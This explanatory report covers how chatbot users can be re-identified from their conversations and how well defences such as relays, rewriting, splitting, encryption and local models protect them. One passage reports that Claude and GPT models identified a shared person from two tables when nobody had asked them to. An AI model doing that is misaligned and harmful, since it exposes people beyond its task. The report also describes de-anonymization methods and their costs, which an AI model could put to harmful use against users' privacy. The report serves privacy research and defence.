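The agent made one confirmed identification from 30 conversations, a rate of about 3%. At most 12 people took part in those conversations, so it identified at least one in 12 of them. However, these people were researchers with public career histories, and the 30 conversations were the most revealing of nearly 2,000. Ko and colleagues rightly say that their case studies can't show how often people would be identified in practice.

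They also tried the method on 40 AOL search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. They had excluded people who identified themselves directly, for example by searching for their own name. The agent proposed 10 identities that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Each history contained more than 200 searches, which gave the agent far more information than a typical chat would.

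A model may also identify somebody when nobody has asked it to. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten records each, with one person in common, and asked an ordinary question that required both tables. In one set of 20 tasks, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person 16 times and GPT-5 three times. The experiment used invented tables, not chats, but it suggests that an analyst who only wants to study how people use a chatbot could unintentionally learn a user's name.

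### Chats released to other people

Users can't know who will eventually hold their conversations. Some collections, such as WildChat, are public, and companies may share chats with contractors. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

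Courts can also order a provider to hand over conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. The court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its objection that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's answers, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

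The district court upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and OpenAI has complied. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it used a process meant to remove or mask private information, and that access controls limit what the publishers can copy or print.

The parties disagreed about how much to mask. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its conduct in the case. They say that the first version of the data, delivered in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. The magistrate judge called it "unusable," and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.

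Removing only names and similar details would leave many other facts that a searcher could use. Wen and Li took 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, and applied a standard masking tool to them. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of the masked interviews. OpenAI may have masked much more than this tool does, so the figure doesn't measure the risk from OpenAI's data.

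In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The two sides still had to discuss privacy protections for these conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). The case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment in November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

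The publishers are looking for copied articles, not people, and the access controls should make misuse harder. But if a collection like this leaked, somebody could search it selectively. Suppose 1.6% of the 20 million conversations were worth investigating, the same share that Ko and colleagues selected from their group's chats. At $1–4 each, trying to identify the people who wrote those roughly 313,000 conversations would cost about $0.3–1.3 million, plus the cost of selecting the conversations. Most of the searches would probably fail, but a 1% success rate would identify about 3,000 people.

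None of the 20 million conversations came from customers who use OpenAI's programming interface. Relays usually reach models through such an interface, so this order probably didn't affect relay users, though a future order could.

### Why a large relay gives little help

A relay with millions of users protects them well from a provider that knows only which relay sent a prompt. It protects them much less from someone who uses facts in the conversation to search for its author, because the number of people who fit those facts doesn't depend on which relay the author used.

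Suppose M people in a country fit the facts in a conversation, including the author, and a share s of the population uses the relay. If the other matching people are as likely to use it as anyone else, the expected number of matching users is

1 + (M − 1) × s.

For a country of 60 million people, this gives:

| People in the country who fit the facts | Matches in a relay with 60,000 users | Matches in a relay with 6 million users | Matches if everyone uses the relay |
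|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 101 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 1.05 | 5.9 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A larger relay can leave more suspects for an observer who has its customer list, but never more than M. A searcher without the list has to consider all M people whatever the relay's size. If the chemistry teacher is the only person in the country who fits the conversation, they are the only suspect, even if everyone else uses the same relay.

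The Hacker News test also suggests that adding candidates protects privacy only a little. When Lermen and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people their system found at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. They estimate that it would still find about 45% among a million candidates, assuming the trend continues well beyond the range they tested.

A relay can still help by keeping a person's conversations apart. The agent in Ko and colleagues' test received all 30 conversations together and could combine clues from several. If whoever holds the text can't link the conversations, each one could describe many people. But Pham and colleagues' clustering tests suggest that the provider may be able to link them anyway.

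## What rewriting, splitting and encrypting prompts can protect

A relay changes how a prompt reaches the provider but does not change its text. Users can also change the text, spread it over separate conversations, or keep the provider from reading it. Each of these defences is meant to break at least one of three links: between the sender and the proxy that submits the prompt, between prompts from the same person, and between the text and its author.

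### Rewriting against account matching

Pham and colleagues repeated their matching attack on conversations that software had altered in one of three ways:

- StyleRemix uses a language model to change the style of a text. In the benchmark it made every prompt formal, so that different people's prompts would sound alike.
- The Open Anonymity Project's scrubber replaces names, addresses and project names with numbered labels. It also removes emoji, catchphrases and odd punctuation.
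- PromptEmbad, which Pham and colleagues designed themselves, leaves the user's words unchanged and adds a final message. The message misleads the provider's embedding model into treating the conversation as one about something else, such as beekeeping.

A program found messages for PromptEmbad by writing many candidates, measuring how far each one moved a conversation's embedding, and keeping the best. One version could query the Google embedding model that the attack used, while the other could use only small local models.

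None of the three substantially lowered the share of users whom the provider identified at least once. For the first two, this is because embeddings depend heavily on the subject. If U3 writes "my harmonium bellows r leaking!!!" and StyleRemix turns it into a polite request for advice on leaking harmonium bellows, the new version still resembles U3's earlier conversation about bellows. The scrubber is designed to keep technical details, since the model needs them to answer.

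PromptEmbad reduced clustering more than the other two, especially when it could query the Google model. But a provider that knows about the trick can look for such messages and delete them, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge.

They also had a language model rate how much of the original content remained, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scrubber scored about 4.8, and StyleRemix scored 4.5 on coding conversations and 4.2 on WildChat. PromptEmbad scored a perfect 5, but they had instructed the rating model to ignore added messages, so the score doesn't show whether a chatbot would still answer the question about bellows after reading a final message about bees.

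### Why one missed conversation is enough

Because one correct match is enough to identify a user in the benchmark, a defence has to work on nearly all of that person's conversations. Suppose the provider has the same independent chance of attributing each conversation:

| Chance per conversation | At least one of 20 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
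| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |

If each conversation has a 5% chance of being matched to its sender without a defence, preventing half of the matches lowers a person's risk of at least one match in 20 conversations only to 40%. Lowering it to 10% requires preventing nine matches in ten. Even the weaker defence has some value, because the provider attributes half as many conversations on average, but the benchmark's main measure barely reflects this improvement.

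### Rewriting against web searches

Since masking names did little to stop agents that search the web, Wen and Li also tried stronger changes on the same 143 artificial interviews. The table gives the average success rate of 12 model setups:

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
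| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Risky passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

To find the risky passages, Wen and Li gave a language model records of earlier attacks, including the agents' searches. The model marked the passages that had helped the agents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark passages in new interviews. Such passages often contain no names, but a job description, a project and a span of years can together be enough to identify the person interviewed.

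False details gave the most protection for the fewest changes, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. A false detail in a prompt can also spoil the answer or point to somebody else. Wen and Li got better results by telling the searching models to respect privacy, which cut the average to 21.6%, but a provider that wanted to identify someone would leave that instruction out.

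Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, developed a rewriting system called AURA for this kind of attack. It works in three stages:

1. A model with web search lists the details in a text that could identify its author, beyond standard ones such as age and occupation.
2. Another model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. The system compares the result with the original and masks every passage that changed.
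3. A model writes several replacements for the masked passages. The system picks the version that reveals least and, if there is a tie, the one that keeps more useful information.

They tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews whose authors a search had previously identified. Three models then tried to identify the authors from the rewritten text. To measure what survived, Li and colleagues checked whether a reader could still recover facts about the interviewees together with what they had said:

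| Method | Authors identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking tool | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One detailed request to a language model | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One short request to a language model | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier system that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with a list of risks for each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The detailed request protected people less than the short one, probably because it also told the model what to preserve. AURA did better than the earlier system on both measures, but it still lost about a quarter of the information. Researchers studying a thousand interviews may accept that loss more readily than someone who needs one good answer.

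AURA also needs access to the original text. Li and colleagues built it for organisations that already hold the data and want to publish it. A user who wanted to hide a prompt from a provider would have to run the models on their own computer. Li and colleagues did the rewriting with open models that can run locally, but they ran them through an online service. Even if a user ran the models locally, the web searches in the first stage could reveal the risky details to a search company.

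### What users notice and what answers lose

People who edit their own prompts first have to notice what those prompts reveal about them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts that each revealed one of eight attributes, such as age or occupation, and asked which of the attributes a language model could infer. Participants spotted the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%.

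The participants then learned the right answer and tried to rewrite the text to hide it. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given a simple instruction. One text mentioned a ghost at Munich's Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so a model could still infer Munich. One participant wrote only about a local ghost story and an executed man, which hid the city.

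Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but the least effective. Omitting details, generalizing them and adding ambiguity all worked better. The texts were artificial and the participants knew the study was about privacy, so people may notice even less in their own chats. Hiding one attribute is also easier than hiding an identity, which a combination of attributes can reveal.

Removing details can make the answers worse. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models the same test questions with and without placeholders for names, places and similar details. The largest average drop was 6.9 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-72B. The effect varied greatly between tasks:

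| Task | Model | Original score | Score with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from several supplied documents | GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Questions based on common misconceptions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The score also depended on the type of replacement. On a set of reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each name had its own numbered placeholder, 0.58 when all names of one type had the same label, and 0.52 when a single marker replaced everything. Numbered placeholders let the model tell people and places apart. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference.

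These results probably overstate how much careful editing would worsen a model's answers. In a question about solar eclipses, the software substituted placeholders for "Earth" and "Sun", words nobody needs to hide, and the model got the answer wrong. Deußer and colleagues also tested fairly old models, and newer ones may do better.

### Splitting one history into several

Splitting cuts the link between prompts. The simplest way is to start a new session for each subject, because continuing a chat resends its earlier turns. The sessions also need separate access keys or tokens, and they must not reach the provider from the same network address.

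Suppose U3, in the 12-user network, sends eight harmonium questions through randomly chosen proxies. One question alone can't identify U3, but a linked series of t questions does so with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵗ⁻¹:

| What the provider can link | Chance of identifying U3 at least once | Questions attributed to U3 on average |
|---|---|---|
| One series of eight | 99% | 7.9 |
| Two series of four | 98% | 7 |
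| Four series of two | 94% | 4 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |

Splitting the questions into pairs halves what the provider learns, but the provider almost certainly still identifies U3 at some point. All eight questions are about a harmonium, so the provider would probably link them by subject. Splitting by subject makes more sense. The provider might still work out that U3 restores harmoniums, but it wouldn't connect U3 with a separate question about epilepsy.

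Splitting also stops facts from accumulating. Take the chemistry teacher from the previous section, and suppose that four facts about them are independent in a country of 60 million people:

| Conversation | Facts it reveals | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking bellows | Restores harmoniums (1 in 50,000) | 1,200 |
| Lesson plan | Teaches chemistry (1 in 2,000) and lives in a certain county (1 in 100) | 300 |
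| Shaking hands | Takes epilepsy medication (1 in 200) | 300,000 |
| All three, linked | All four facts | Almost certainly only the author |

If the provider correctly links just the first two conversations, the expected number of other people who fit both is 0.006, so a single link can undo most of the protection.

The teacher gets a less informed answer in exchange for this protection. The conversation about shaking hands doesn't mention that the teacher works with glue and solvents while restoring instruments, or handles chemicals at school. The model may therefore focus on the medication and miss another cause. The teacher could add "I sometimes work with solvents." If this is true of one person in 50, about 6,000 people still fit the description.

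Using a separate relay for each subject doesn't help much if the relays forward prompts to the same provider, which can compare the texts. Sending each subject to a different provider works better, because no single provider receives the whole history. A leak or a court order could still bring the parts together.

Pham and colleagues didn't test users who split their prompts by subject. These users' conversations should be harder to cluster than those in the benchmark, because embeddings depend so much on subject. But they would have to avoid repeating details such as a rare job or a child's age.

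### Mixing real prompts with invented ones

Another approach is to leave the real prompt intact and hide it among invented ones. *SharedRequest* does this for groups of users who ask similar questions. Suppose the delivery driver wants to know whether an employer has to hear about epilepsy:

1. The driver's software separates the general question from the word "epilepsy" and encrypts that word so that only the provider can read it. It also suggests alternatives, such as diabetes, asthma and migraine.
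2. An intermediary groups the request with others that ask the same general question. It adds invented versions, using a small language model to reject implausible ones, and shuffles the batch.
3. The provider decrypts the batch and answers every version. It disguises each answer with a secret that the driver's software supplied, so the intermediary can return the answer without reading it.

The provider can't tell which version the driver sent, or whether anyone with epilepsy sent one. The intermediary learns the general question and the alternatives, so it could guess that the hidden word is a medical condition.

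In tests with three sets of questions, answers to full prompts were about as good as ordinary answers. Shortening the prompts first, which makes them easier to group, lowered answer quality by about 5%. Classifiers trained to separate real prompts from invented ones scored at most 63%, compared with about 80% when the intermediary didn't filter out implausible versions.

The system cut query costs by up to a factor of 5.6, but only compared with sending each user's invented prompts separately. It saved the most when many people asked the same general question. A question about restoring a rare harmonium would probably be alone in its batch, and the word "harmonium" might be in the part everyone can see.

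Follow-up questions can also reveal the real condition. If the first batch mentions epilepsy, diabetes, asthma and migraine, and a linked follow-up mentions epilepsy, gout, eczema and anaemia, only epilepsy appears in both. This is an intersection attack on conditions instead of people. The driver's software could avoid it by using the same alternatives throughout the conversation.

Users also have to trust the intermediary not to collude with the provider, because the intermediary knows which prompts it invented. *SharedRequest* describes a version with several intermediaries, all of which would have to collude with the provider to break the protection.

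### Rewriting with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy can also apply to the text of a prompt. DP-MLM, which both Li et al. and Pham et al. tested, goes through a text word by word. At each position, it uses a language model to find replacements that fit the context, then picks one at random. For any two words the user might have written there, the chance of getting a particular replacement differs by at most a factor of e^ε.

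Differentially private rewriting covers risks that k-anonymity doesn't. Suppose the rewriting has ε = 1 for the whole prompt, and the provider initially considers epilepsy and asthma equally likely to be the prompt's subject. After reading the rewritten prompt, the provider can't be more than e/(1 + e), or 73%, sure of either. This holds whatever else the provider knows, even if the sender is the relay's only user. k-Anonymity gives no protection when there is only one user, and it doesn't hide a condition that all k possible senders share.

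If the provider links two prompts about the same condition, each rewritten with ε = 1, the maximum certainty rises to 88%. The guarantee covers only the text, so if the driver uses a named account, the provider still knows who sent the rewritten prompt.

In practice, rewriting a whole prompt with a small total ε leaves very little of its meaning. Li and colleagues tested values from 10 to 140 for each word. Under the guarantee at ε = 10, the provider could be more than 99.99% sure which of two equally likely words the user had written, and a 45-word prompt would have a total ε of 450. Yet the searching models identified none of the 53 authors at this setting. The rewriting had destroyed all the information that Li and colleagues measured, so the text was useless to the user too.

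At ε = 140, the rewritten interviews kept 59.3% of the information, and the models identified 4 to 10 of the authors. AURA has no mathematical guarantee but kept more information and usually protected more people. Results for coding conversations were even worse at ε = 100 per word. More than half received the lowest quality rating, and the provider could still identify about 40–50% of known users at least once.

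### Keeping the provider from reading the prompt

A provider that never sees a prompt's text can't use it to identify the author. Confidential hardware, encrypted computation and local models are all meant to keep the text from the provider, but they require users to trust different things.

Confidential hardware keeps a program's memory encrypted and isolated from the company that operates the computer. In *Confidential Prompting*, Li, Gim and Zhong (2024) propose keeping each user's prompt in its own process on a protected virtual machine. Before sending anything, the user's device can check a signed report of which software is running. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and that software, and trust that neither the chip nor the software has a flaw that lets the prompt leak. Pham and colleagues list systems from Apple, Google and Meta, but note that such systems work only with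 certain models or providers. A relay can't add this protection if the provider doesn't offer it.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. As a simplified example, suppose a user wants a server to calculate 3x + 2 for the secret number 5. The user adds 100 and sends 105. The server returns 3 × 105 + 2 = 317, and the user subtracts 3 × 100 to get 17. Fully homomorphic encryption is far stronger than this disguise and also lets the server multiply hidden numbers together.

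Language models use some functions that can't be built exactly from addition and multiplication, so the software approximates them. It also has to refresh the encrypted numbers regularly so the calculation can continue. Both steps take a lot of computing.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's model Llama 3 8B this way in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*. Processing a prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a processor common in data centres. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. If an H100 cost $3 an hour to rent, the prompt would cost about 8 cents on one processor and 17 cents on eight.

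These times cover only the processing of the prompt, and the model needs further calculations for each token of the answer. Llama 3 8B is also much smaller than the leading hosted models. Long conversations are harder still, though Stehlé (2026) describes a system that handles thousands of tokens by encrypting only the sensitive part. The user then has to decide which part is sensitive, and people in the 240-person study did this badly.

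With full encryption, users don't have to trust the provider with the content. But Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and they treat prompt length and running time as public. Encryption also doesn't hide the user's account or network address.

Secure multi-party computation avoids some of the heavy encryption by dividing the data between computers. For example, one server might receive 12 and another −7, which add up to 5, but neither share reveals that number on its own. The servers have to exchange large amounts of data while they calculate, and users have to trust the operators not to combine the shares.

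Running a model locally removes the provider. One of the open models that Li and colleagues used has 27 billion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The user has to trust only their own device and software, but gives up the abilities of larger hosted models. If the local model searches the web, its queries can still reveal what the user is asking about.

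People can also combine a local model with a hosted one. The driver could ask a local model about epilepsy and send everything else to the hosted model through a relay, or have the local model rewrite sensitive prompts before they go to the hosted one. The Open Anonymity Project's scrubber uses a model with about 120 billion parameters, which would need around 60 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. Few home computers can run that, so another server may have to read the original prompt in order to rewrite it for the provider.

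The table compares these defences, when used without a relay, with a relay that only removes names and addresses.

| Defence | Sender to proxy | Prompt to prompt | Prompt to person | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | Cuts it | No effect | No effect | Trust in the relay |
| StyleRemix or the scrubber | No effect | Weakens it slightly | Little effect | Slightly worse prompts |
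| PromptEmbad | No effect | Weakens it | Little effect | Fails if the provider removes the added message |
| AURA | No effect | Not tested | Weakens it greatly against web searches | About a quarter of the information |
| DP-MLM with a low ε | No effect | Probably cuts it | Cuts it | An unusable prompt |
| Separate sessions by subject | Gives the provider fewer linked queries | Weakens it | Limits the facts in each part | Lost context |
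| *SharedRequest* | Cuts it | Little effect | Hides only the marked details | No collusion, and many similar questions |
| Confidential hardware | No effect | Cuts it for content | Cuts it for content | Trust in the chip and software |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | No effect | Cuts it for content | Cuts it for content | Very slow, even with small models |
| Local model | No proxy needed | No prompts reach a provider | No prompts reach a provider | Suitable hardware and a smaller model |
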